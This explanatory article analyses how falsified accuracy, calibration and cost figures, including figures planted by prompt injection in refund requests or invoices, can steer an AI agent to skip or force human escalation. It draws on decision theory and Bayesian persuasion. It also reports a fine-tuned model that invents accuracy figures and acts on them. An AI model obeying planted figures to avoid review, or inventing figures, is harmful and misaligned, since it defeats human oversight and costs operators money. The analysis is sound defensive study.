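# How attackers can steer an AI agent's choice to act or escalate by falsifying confidence and cost signals

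## When should an agent act, and when should it escalate to a human?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things such as pay a bill or take down a post. Many agents can either carry out their own decision, which is called *acting*, or pass the decision to a person or a larger, more expensive model, which is called *escalating*. Designers need a rule for choosing between the two, because an agent that never escalates repeats its mistakes at scale and one that always escalates saves no work. The usual rule compares the expected cost of acting with the cost of a review. To apply it, the agent needs to know how likely it is to be right, what an error would cost and what a review would cost. It often gets these figures from a tool, another agent or a line in its instructions, and anyone who can falsify them may be able to steer the choice. A well-designed agent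 can discount figures from a suspect source, so how far an attacker can steer it is a question for economists who study persuasion as well as for security researchers.

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has read a request and concluded that the shop owes the customer a refund. It can pay, or it can send the request to an employee, whose time costs the shop $10. A wrong refund costs the shop $40.

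### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's conclusion is right. If the agent acts, then with probability p nothing goes wrong, and with probability 1 − p the shop loses $40. Acting therefore costs (1 − p) × $40 on average. Escalating costs $10 whatever p is. Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × 40 ≤ 10.

Divide both sides by 40 and this becomes 1 − p ≤ 0.25, or p ≥ 0.75. The same steps work for any pair of costs, and they give the general rule that the agent should act when p is at least

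threshold = 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost).

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold alone minimises expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is exact. The language models they tested followed the rule only loosely.

A request with a clear receipt and a matching delivery record might put p at 0.95. Acting then costs 0.05 × $40 = $2 on average, compared with $10 for a review, so the agent should pay. If the photograph of the damaged goods is blurred and p is only 0.60, acting costs 0.40 × $40 = $16 on average, so the agent should escalate.

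The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The cost ratio, R, is the error cost divided by the review cost, and the threshold is 1 − 1/R. For the refund agent, R is 4, so the threshold is 75%. The threshold is 50% when R is 2, 90% when R is 10 and 98% when R is 50. A business whose error and review costs are both a thousand times the shop's should use the same 75% threshold.

The decision also doesn't depend on how far p lies above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 80%. Once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, learning whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 changes nothing. Engineers can therefore use rough estimates, but an attacker can also change the decision by pushing the estimate just above the threshold, without making the agent certain.

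The derivation assumed that the employee is always right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption and subtracts the reviewer's error rate from the threshold. If the shop's employee misjudges one request in ten, escalating costs $10 plus 0.10 × $40, or $14, and the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. If the employee is wrong three times in four, the threshold falls to zero and escalation is never worth the money. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for an agent that escalates to a stronger model, using that model's reliability instead of the human's. Lonkar also limits the share of cases escalated to what reviewers have time for, which can rule out a threshold that would be best on cost alone.

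### Chow's rule and its descendants

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, derived it for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, assigned one loss to a misread character, a smaller one to a rejected character and the smallest to a correct reading. In the simplest case the machine should name a character only if its probability reaches

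(misreading loss − rejection loss) ÷ (misreading loss − correct-reading loss).

Put in $40, $10 and $0 and the answer is again 75%.

Later researchers more often credit Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which added a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Kanal explained in *Patterns in Pattern Recognition* (1974) that an engineer can use this relation to calculate how many errors a machine makes from how often it rejects, without knowing any of the correct answers. He also reported a warning from researchers who had tried this that the predicted error rate can be very inaccurate if the model behind the probabilities is inaccurate.

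The same idea goes by several names. In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest, balancing the share it answers against the errors it makes on them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach back to Chow, and *READY or Not* (2026) applies it to business agents' choice to accept or escalate. In learning to defer, designers train the part that decides who answers together with the part that answers. The ideal system in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) defers whenever the human expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. In a model cascade, a cheaper model handles the cases it can and passes the rest to a more expensive one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a current example, in which the judging model JEV keeps the verdicts it is confident about and escalates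 the others to GPT-6.

### Why the rule needs calibration

All of these methods depend on an estimated probability. Chow assumed the statistics of smudged print were known, but conceded that they are hard to estimate realistically. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, states that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data as a partial fix.

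The rule requires calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose the refund agent rates its conclusions on 100 requests at 80%. If it is calibrated, about 80 of those conclusions are right, and paying all 100 requests loses about 20 × $40 = $800, less than the $1,000 cost of reviewing them. If only 60 are right, the agent still applies the rule correctly to the 80% figure and pays all 100, but the shop loses 40 × $40 = $1,600.

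DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent which overstates p by a fixed amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. A refund agent with a 75% threshold that is 15 points overconfident therefore starts paying at a true probability of 60%. An underconfident agent escalates work it could have done. Shaikh shows that, for an agent using the correct threshold, the extra expected cost per decision is at most the error cost multiplied by the average gap between estimated and true probability. With a $40 error and an average gap of 10 points, the limit is $4 per request.

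Calibration alone does not make a signal useful, as Shaikh also points out. Suppose half the shop's requests have a 98% chance of being genuine and the other half a 58% chance, and the agent reports 78% for every one. Its reports are calibrated, because 78% of all the requests are genuine. But it pays them all, at an average cost of $8.80 per request. An agent that could tell the two groups apart would pay the first and escalate the second, at an average cost of $5.40.

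One common measure, the Brier score, penalises both faults. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 15 language models, each of which answered 200 four-option questions three times. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The paper emphasises that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, although the top two are tied to three decimals. The five worst scorers are better evidence that a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated, because several of them had reasonable accuracy.

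Newer models still have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models from six labs, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. A refund agent that acts at 75% confidence would have acted on all 120. Confidence scores can be much more reliable on suitable tasks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 24 of the 1,155 verdicts to which JEV assigned at least 90% probability were wrong on one benchmark, and 9 of 138 were wrong on a harder one.

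### Where the figures come from, and who could write them

Any errors in the figures so far have been accidental. Whether an attacker could plant one depends on the channel through which the figure reaches the agent. Of the six channels that matter, four carry confidence signals, meaning any figures or statements the agent uses to judge how likely it is to be right. The other two carry information about the cost of a review or an error, and about the value of a review.

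The model's own score comes from the probabilities it computes while generating text. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token, so software can read off how much more probable "pay" was than "refuse". *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) feeds such probabilities, along with other features of the output, to a second, simpler model that predicts whether a content-moderation verdict is correct. Only the system's operator can set this kind of score directly, but the score also depends on the input, which the customer writes in the refund case.

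Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. The model generates this number as text rather than reading it from the internal score. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same difficult questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher on average. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason: the models it examined encode their likely accuracy and their stated confidence almost independently of each other. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated confidence may partly reflect how the prompt frames the question, so anyone whose words reach the model, including the customer, could influence it.

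An agent gets a tool's claimed accuracy from an outside source. The shop might pay for a fraud-checking service with a claimed accuracy of 93% on requests of a given type. The service's supplier writes that figure, but an intruder who had broken into the service or its connection with the agent could also write it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models a similar signal, a sentence stating, for instance, that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved.

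Another agent's report can determine whether work is escalated to a reviewer. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a workflow in which a screening model either passes another agent's work or escalates it, and flawed work that it passes is never reviewed. If 10% of the work is flawed and the screener catches 80% of that, 2% of all work passes with flaws and without review. The reporting agent's operator could falsify its report, and whoever controls what the agent reads could do so less directly.

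Cost signals are statements of what an error or a review would cost. An agent cannot observe these costs, so it has to rely on what it is told. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the agent in one sentence of the prompt that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. Bachar and colleagues calculated review cost from reviewers' time and hourly pay, which is easy to audit. They based error cost on a projection of the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave, and a falsified projection would look much like an honest one. The staff who maintain the agent's instructions write these figures, but an outsider could also supply them by inserting text that resembles a policy notice.

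Finally, Lonkar's version of the rule requires the agent to estimate how reliable the human is. Lonkar wants this reliability measured, for example by sampling how often reviewers accept a machine's errors. Whoever keeps the records behind the estimate could alter it, and careless or dishonest reviewers could distort it through the decisions they log.

Most outsiders cannot access a supplier's database or the shop's instructions, but they can use prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model reads to change what the model does or concludes. For example, a customer could hide a fake accuracy figure for a tool, or a fake notice about review costs, in a refund request or an attached invoice. The text would appear to come from a channel the customer has no right to write to.

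### Two directions of attack

In a suppressed escalation, an attacker makes the agent act when it should have escalated. With the blurred photograph, the attacker gets the agent to treat a 60% case as a 75% one, which raises the shop's expected cost from $10 to $16. The obvious motive is fraud, since a customer making a false claim would not want an employee to look at it.

Forced escalation is the reverse, where the attacker makes the agent escalate a case it should have handled itself. If the request with the clear receipt goes to an employee, the shop spends $10 to avoid an expected loss of $2. The attacker can still gain even though the request gets closer scrutiny than it needed, because reviewers have limited hours and filling their queue with sound requests leaves them less time for the doubtful ones. In a model cascade, a user may force escalation simply to get the expensive model's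 answer at the operator's expense.

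## What does a false accuracy or cost figure do to an agent that believes it?

If the refund agent believes every figure it receives and applies the threshold rule correctly, whoever writes the figures controls the decision. An attacker who can set p can get any request paid by stating 75% or more, or sent to the employee by stating less. Better reasoning would not prevent this, because the agent's arithmetic is already correct. The open questions are how much the shop loses and how large a lie the attacker needs.

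### The price of a false accuracy figure

A supplier who adds 15 points to every accuracy figure lowers the agent's effective threshold from 75% to 60%, just as 15 points of overconfidence in the agent itself would. Subtracting 15 points raises the threshold to 90%.

The loss from one wrong decision is the difference between the average cost of acting and the cost of escalating. For a suppressed escalation it is

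(1 − p) × $40 − $10,

where p is the true probability. This comes to $6 for the request with the blurred photograph (p = 0.60) and reaches $30 if the agent's conclusion is certainly wrong. For a forced escalation the subtraction runs the other way. The loss is $8 for the request with the clear receipt (p = 0.95), and it can never exceed the $10 review.

For any pair of costs, then, a suppressed escalation loses at most the error cost minus the review cost, and a forced escalation at most the review cost. The first maximum is R − 1 times the second. That is three times for the refund agent, nine times when R is 10 and 49 times when R is 50. The businesses with most to lose from an error therefore have the most lopsided exposure. (The $10 limit leaves out any harm from filling the employee's queue.)

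Small lies don't have this asymmetry. A 15-point shift in either direction costs at most 0.15 × $40 = $6 on any one request, because the worst-affected request is the one that the shift only just moves across the threshold. Large lies are asymmetric because there are 75 points below the threshold and only 25 above it, which at 40 cents a point gives the maximum losses of $30 and $10.

The total loss also depends on who is lying. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a week, of which 100 have true probabilities spread evenly between 60% and 75%. A supplier who inflates every figure by 15 points changes only those 100 decisions, at an average loss of $3 each, or $300 a week. A dishonest customer causes a larger loss per request. Paying a 60% request costs $16 on average because four in ten such requests are wrong, but the customer knows that this particular claim is false. If a false figure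 lets the claim skip the employee's review, the shop loses $40 and saves the $10 review, a net loss of $30, so ten such customers a week cost it as much as the supplier does.

### False costs, and small lies that multiply

An attacker can leave p alone and falsify the costs. The agent acts when p is at least 1 − 1/R, which rearranges to

(1 − p) × R ≤ 1.

The left side is the stated error rate times the stated cost ratio, R. For the blurred photograph it is 0.40 × 4 = 1.6, so the agent escalates. If the agent believes that R is 2.5 or less, the product falls to 1 or below and the agent pays. An attacker could cause this by claiming that a review costs $16 instead of $10, or that a wrong refund costs $25 instead of $40. For the clear receipt the product is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the agent escalates only if it believes that R exceeds 20, for example because a policy notice puts the cost of a wrong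 refund above $200.

A false cost figure usually affects every request, while a false accuracy figure may affect only one. If a false line in the agent's instructions puts R at 2.5, the threshold drops to 60% for every request until somebody corrects the line. If it puts R at 1 or less, the agent pays every request.

The rule uses only the product of the error rate and the cost ratio R, so falsifying either one can have the same effect. Dividing R by 1.6 changes exactly the same decisions as dividing every stated error rate by 1.6, and an auditor who saw only the decisions could not tell which had happened. The attacker can also falsify several figures by smaller amounts. At p = 0.60, the attacker needs to cut the product from 1.6 to 1. This requires understating one figure by 37.5%, or both by only 21%, with an error rate of 31.6% instead of 40% and a cost ratio of 3.16 instead of 4. If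 the attacker can falsify the error rate and both costs in the ratio, an error rate of 34.2%, an error cost of $34.20 and a review cost of $11.70 are enough, and none of them is more than 17% from the truth. A check that examined each figure separately and flagged discrepancies of 20% would pass all three.

If the agent accounts for mistakes by the reviewer, an attacker can also falsify the reviewer's reliability. Claiming that the employee is right only 85% of the time lowers the refund agent's threshold from 75% to 60%, even if p and both costs stay the same. This attack mainly suppresses escalations. It can't force them if the employee really is always right, because that reliability can't be overstated. Shaikh also counts what the agent would still have to spend to finish the job itself. Overstating that expense can force escalations, since each $4 claimed raises the refund agent's threshold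 by 10 points.

### How language models use true figures

Real language models may not behave like the agent in these calculations. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran the most direct test of this, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted decisions that people had already made: whether a guest kept or canceled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

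Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and an accuracy signal, a sentence reporting how well a simple statistical model predicted cases of that type. It then made its own prediction and explained it in a sentence. In the second, it saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The signals were all true, and the basic version did not mention costs.

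Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed greatly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate stayed above half even when the stated accuracy was perfect. An attacker would therefore need very different false figures for different models, and for the last two, a false accuracy figure alone might never stop most escalations.

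The downward slopes are weaker evidence of steerability than they look. The signals were true, so a higher stated accuracy always came with an easier type of case, and a model could have responded to the case instead of the number. On a fifth set of cases, ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated at least 68% of the time with or without a signal.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then gave two of the models a cost statement that set R to 4, the same value as for the refund agent, and let them reason longer before answering. Each score is the share of decisions that matched the correct rule.

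| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and cost statement | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, cost statement and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The cost statement had almost no effect on Qwen until the model could also reason. GPT-5-mini made some use of it even at OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting, possibly because that setting does not turn reasoning off completely.

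Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to copy the accuracy from the signal, convert it to an error rate, multiply by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. Training covered six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and left out the film data. The trained model made 98.3% to 100% of decisions correctly on every dataset and wording, including the film data.

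When the signal was missing, the model's score fell to about 84%. It followed the same steps but made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At a cost ratio of 50, the made-up figure did no harm because the threshold is 98%, so the model would escalate at either 75% or 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, the same figures are at or just above the threshold, so the model tended to act regardless of the case, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct.

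DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju never gave this model a false signal, but there are strong grounds to infer that an attacker could steer it with one. No step in the trained procedure checks the stated accuracy. If the signal puts a 60% case at 80%, the procedure gives 0.20 × 4 = 0.8, which is below 1, and the model acts. The runs without a signal also come close to the missing experiment, because in them the model wrote a wrong accuracy figure itself and then followed it.

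### Tests with invented figures

In other experiments, the researchers made up the figures or attached them to the wrong cases. None of these was an attack on a working escalation system, but they show how much a baseless number can change a model's behavior.

The largest effect comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), in which raising a made-up accuracy figure led Google's Gemma 3 12B to abandon answers it had been much more confident in. Gemma answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then read that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other option. The other model did not exist. When Gemma could not see its first answer and the stated accuracy was 50%, it usually switched if its initial confidence had been below 77%. That cut-off rose to 92%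 for a stated accuracy of 60%, and to 96% for 70%.

The stated accuracy also had far more influence than it should have. On a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should change nothing, and a 70% adviser should overturn only answers held with less than 70% confidence. Averaged over all the stated accuracies, Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer and 85% of the time when that answer was hidden.

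Yet *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found almost no response to a similar figure. The seven open-weight models it tested could answer a question themselves or consult an expert. When consultation was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. The test changed the stated accuracy but kept the same questions, so it avoids the problem with the true signals above.

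The two results are compatible if the contradiction caused most of the effect in the first. Gemma had already read the opposing answer when it decided, whereas the models in the second experiment had to choose before the expert gave an opinion. Kumaran and Fleming's data support this explanation, because Gemma gave opposing advice about two and a half times the weight it should have, but gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight.

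Reliability labels on search results had only a small effect on how often models repeated false content. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) attached these labels to false search results and instructed six models to take them into account. The models repeated the false content 74.9% of the time when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low". With numerical labels, the rates were 73.7% at 0.95 and 71.5% at 0.10. Falsely claiming high reliability helps an attacker little here, mostly because the models accepted the content almost as readily when the label was low.

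*When Derived Measurements Mislead* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3-8B on cases where it had accepted a wearable sensor's report of a regular heartbeat that a more reliable recording contradicted. The model then received a score for how trustworthy the sensor reading was. It corrected about 45% of its errors when the score came from the right patient, but only about 19% when it came from a different patient. Some of the other patients' scores must have been right by chance, so a deliberately false score might do more harm than this comparison suggests.

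### Why stated costs move untrained models so little

Changing a stated cost seems to affect agents even less than changing a stated accuracy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain, with one point for a right answer and a stated penalty for a wrong one. As the penalty rises from 0.1 to 100 points, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99%. The models hardly changed how often they abstained, even on very hard questions where abstaining was usually the better choice. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports a similar result for robots' requests for help. No model's rate of asking followed the stated cost of a question as it rose from 1 to 10, although acting became the better choice at about 5.3. One model, a version of Qwen, asked every time at every cost.

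You et al. tested an extreme case in which the cost of consulting an expert was so high that even a correct answer from the expert left the model with fewer points than a wrong answer of its own. All seven models still consulted the expert, in 21% to 94% of trials. In a wider set of 46 models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 16 clearly did so more than half the time, while in 18 the rate was not reliably above 5%. Irrelevant wording sometimes had more effect than the cost. Adding that the expert would reply after zero seconds, at no cost in points, increased consultation by up to 23 percentage points. An attacker might therefore steer an untrained model more effectively, though less predictably, by changing the phrasing than by falsifying the cost.

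The models could read the accuracy and cost figures but seemed to struggle to turn them into a decision. In a purely numerical version of the task, all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when given the accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. This rose to between 83.4% and 99.7% when You et al. gave them the two expected scores already calculated.

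Models respond more when the operator has already converted the costs into a confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The threshold was about as influential as the model's own confidence. An attacker who can write to the instructions might therefore have more effect by falsifying the threshold than by falsifying the costs behind it. But supplying a precomputed figure doesn't always make models respond correctly. In work by You and colleagues, models given the expected score of consulting still did not respond properly to cost in real question answering.

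Untrained models ignore stated costs, which gives them some protection against false figures but leads to bad decisions when the figures are true. Operators therefore have a strong reason to fix this. Fine-tuning by You and colleagues recovered 59% to 87% of the points their models were losing through poor choices. Wang and colleagues instead had ordinary software apply the threshold and make the decision, using the model's stated confidence and the known penalty. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to almost zero.

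Neither group tested its repair with false figures. But software that reads p and R and applies the rule exactly is the believing agent described at the start of this section, so the $30 and $10 limits apply to it. Operators can at least reduce the number of figures it relies on. When You and colleagues moved the choice into software, a single accuracy figure for each model, measured in advance, worked as well as a separate confidence estimate for every question. An attacker who can write only to individual requests cannot change that figure.

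## How far can a biased source steer an agent that knows it is biased?

A better-designed refund agent would consider who supplies its figures. Suppose it knows that the fraud-checking service earns a fee on every refund, so the service has an incentive to get refunds approved even when the shop doesn't owe the money. The agent could ignore the service, but it would then lose any true information the service has. Economists call the study of this problem information design. They call the party that controls the signal (here, the service) the sender, and the party that uses it to decide (here, the agent) the receiver.

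The baseline for judging how much a biased sender harms the shop is the no-signal cost, which is the expected cost of the agent's best choice if it ignored the signal. Suppose the agent's conclusion is right for 60% of requests, and this is also its prior, meaning its belief before it sees any signal. Paying every request would cost an average of $16 per request and escalating every request would cost $10, so the no-signal cost is $10. If a truthful service identified the wrong refunds, the agent would escalate only those 40%, and the average cost would fall to $4. If a service called every refund safe and the agent believed it, the agent would pay them all, at an average cost of $16.

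### A source that commits to a rule

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A sender commits to a rule for turning facts into signals and shows the receiver the rule. The receiver correctly accounts for the rule when it updates its beliefs.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report all results but can choose which tests to run. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation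 to get convictions.

The fraud-checking service can treat the refund agent in the same way. It labels every right refund "safe", adds a share x of the wrong ones, and labels the rest "doubtful". The probability that a refund labeled "safe" is right is then

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4x).

If the service labels half of the wrong refunds "safe" (x = 1/2), a refund with that label has a 75% chance of being right, which is just enough for the agent to pay it. The agent therefore pays 80% of all requests, made up of the 60% that are right and another 20% that are wrong. It would have paid 60% with truthful labels and none without labels. If the service labeled more than half of the wrong refunds "safe", the agent would escalate every request. At 60%, for example, a refund labeled "safe" would have only a 71% chance of being right.

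Out of every 100 requests, the shop now loses $40 on each of 20 wrong refunds and spends $10 on each of 20 reviews. That is $1,000, or $10 a request, the same as the shop would pay with no signal from the service, even though the service gets the outcome it favors four times in five. The shop still misses out on the $6 a request that truthful labels would have saved.

An audit of the escalated requests wouldn't reveal the bias, because all of them are wrong refunds, as they would be with truthful labels. To find it, the shop would have to audit the requests it paid, where one in four is wrong.

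Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best rule with a graph. The horizontal axis is the agent's belief that the refund is right, from 0 to 100%. The vertical axis is 0 where the agent escalates and 1 where it acts, with a single step up at 75%. A string stretched tightly over the step rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top edge of the step, then runs flat. The string's height above the prior is the largest share of cases in which the sender can get the agent to act. At a prior of 60%, that height is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. Economists call this construction concavification.

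It works because correct updating requires only that the agent's beliefs after the signal average out to its prior. In the example, the agent's belief is 75% in four cases out of five and 0% in the fifth, which averages to its prior of 60%. The sender can produce any mixture of beliefs with that average, but none reaches a point above the string.

A source that wants escalations faces the same step in reverse. Suppose the service also sells the human reviews, and the prior is 90%, so an agent without a signal would pay every refund at an average cost of $4 per request. The service labels every wrong refund "doubtful", along with a third of the right ones. The label then covers 10% + 30% = 40% of requests, and 75% of those are right. The agent is indifferent between paying and escalating these requests. If it escalates them all, the reviews cost 0.40 × $10 = $4 per request, the same as with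 no signal. Truthful labels would reduce the cost to $1.

The two results match because of how the agent's expected cost depends on its belief. The cost is $10 for any belief up to 75%, then falls steadily to zero at 100%. A plot of cost against belief bends only downward, so spreading the agent's belief out around its prior can lower the average cost or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The first service spreads beliefs between 0% and 75%, where the line is flat, and the second spreads them between 75% and 100%, where it slopes down steadily, so neither changes the average. A saboteur who only wanted to cost the shop money would face the same limit and could do no better than send noise.

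These examples assume that the agent does what the sender wants when its belief is exactly 75%, but this assumption matters very little. If the agent escalated in a tie, the first service could label 49% of the wrong refunds "safe" instead of 50%, and the agent would still pay 79.6% of requests. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that how the receiver breaks ties doesn't affect the sender's best result if each action the receiver might take is strictly better than the others at some belief. Acting and escalating both meet this condition.

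How far the sender can steer the agent depends on the cost ratio, R. The table shows the most a committed sender can do, first to suppress escalations when the prior is 60% and then to force them when the prior is 99%.

| R | Threshold | Largest share acted on (prior 60%) | Largest share escalated (prior 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 67% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 61% | 50% |

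With truthful labels, the shares would be 60% and 1%. When errors are very expensive, a biased source can suppress very few escalations from a well-informed agent, but it can force many. Although there are few extra errors, each one costs $500 at a review cost of $10 and an R of 50, so the sender still destroys the same $6 of value per request.

### What the limit depends on

A biased source can steer an agent even when the agent knows about the bias. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with a fixed preference can gain whenever the receiver would not already take the sender's preferred action and a slight change of belief would not alter the receiver's choice. Almost any agent that chooses between acting and escalating meets the second condition. Knowing about the bias protects the agent from being left worse off by the steering, but only under assumptions that an attacker may be able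 to break.

The agent must know the sender's rule for labeling refunds. Kamenica (2019) defines Bayesian persuasion to cover only decision makers who understand how the information came about. Let x be the share of wrong refunds that the sender labels "safe". If the agent follows the labels, its average cost is $4 + $12x, because each wrong refund labeled "safe" costs the shop $40 instead of the $10 for a review. An agent that thinks x is one half will keep following the labels if an intruder quietly raises x to 1. Its average cost then rises from $10 to $16, the same as for an agent that believes every label.

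The agent's prior must also be correct. Suppose the agent sets it at 70% when the true figure is 60%. The service can then label 78% of the wrong refunds "safe" before the agent stops trusting the label, and the average cost is $13.33. If the agent sets the prior at 75% or more, it pays every refund even without a label. The prior usually comes from records of past requests, so an attacker who can alter those records doesn't need to alter the signal.

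Finally, the agent must be able to ignore the signal and fall back on its prior. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model could not do this. It made up an accuracy figure when it had none.

The limit also assumes that the agent knows the costs. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) models a principal who can shift both an agent's beliefs and the threshold at which it changes its decision. At each belief, the principal does best either to leave the threshold alone or to move it just far enough to change the decision. Ozbek's model is meant for organizations, where the principal might move the threshold through training or supervision, but an attacker who can falsify cost figures can similarly influence both beliefs and the threshold. If a false review cost lowers the refund agent's threshold to 65%, the service can get 92% of requests paid instead of 80%, and the shop's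 average cost rises to $13.69.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the average. A customer with a false claim still has a one in two chance of getting a "safe" label and a $40 payment. The limit also doesn't cover harm to the review queue, which in the forced case receives 400 of every 1,000 requests, including 300 sound ones.

Commitment is the assumption that fits attackers worst. It suits a supplier that publishes its scoring method and lets customers inspect it, or an agency that rates hospitals by a set procedure, which is Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. It doesn't suit an intruder, who publishes nothing. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) finds that checks on a source's past accuracy can take the place of commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so the 80% figure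 is a ceiling for less trustworthy sources too. But the proof assumes that the receiver correctly anticipates what the sender will do, so it doesn't cover an intruder whom nobody suspects.

### Statements that cost nothing to make

Anything a customer types into a refund request is what economists call cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send, that the receiver can't verify and that no prior commitment constrains. A sender who always wants the same action can achieve nothing this way. If one message made the agent more likely to pay than another, customers with false claims would send it as readily as customers with true ones, and it would stop carrying information. In lecture notes on the subject, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives this as a standard case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. (An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side could do better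 by changing its behavior alone.)

The refund agent should therefore ignore such messages and use its prior. At a prior of 60% it escalates every request, which costs $10. At 90% it pays every request, which costs $4, however much the sender wants reviews. The shop's costs are the same as with the committed senders above, but this sender has no influence. A biased source can steer a well-informed agent only if it has some way to make its statements credible.

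A biased source can still influence an agent that knows about the bias if the two share some interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender whose preferences differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and can convey more when their preferences are closer. Their receiver chooses from a continuous range of actions, but the same reasoning works for an agent that chooses only between acting and escalating.

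Suppose the true probabilities of the shop's requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and only the service can see them. The agent's prior is 50%, and its no-signal cost is $10. The service reimburses part of each wrong refund, so it wants the agent to pay only when the probability is at least 65%. If it reports only whether a request is above or below 65%, the agent can trust the report. The probability averages 82.5% when the service reports "above" and 32.5% when it reports "below", so the agent pays in the first case and escalates in the second. Neither side has a reason to behave differently, and the average cost is $8.95. A service that fully shared the shop's interests would set the threshold at 75% and reduce the average cost to $8.75, so the ten-point difference in preferences costs the shop only 20 cents a request.

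This stops working if the service wants payment at probabilities below 50%. A report of "above" would then imply an average probability of less than 75%, so the agent would escalate whatever the service reported. If the cutoff is exactly 50%, the agent is indifferent between paying and escalating when it hears "above", and its cost is back at $10.

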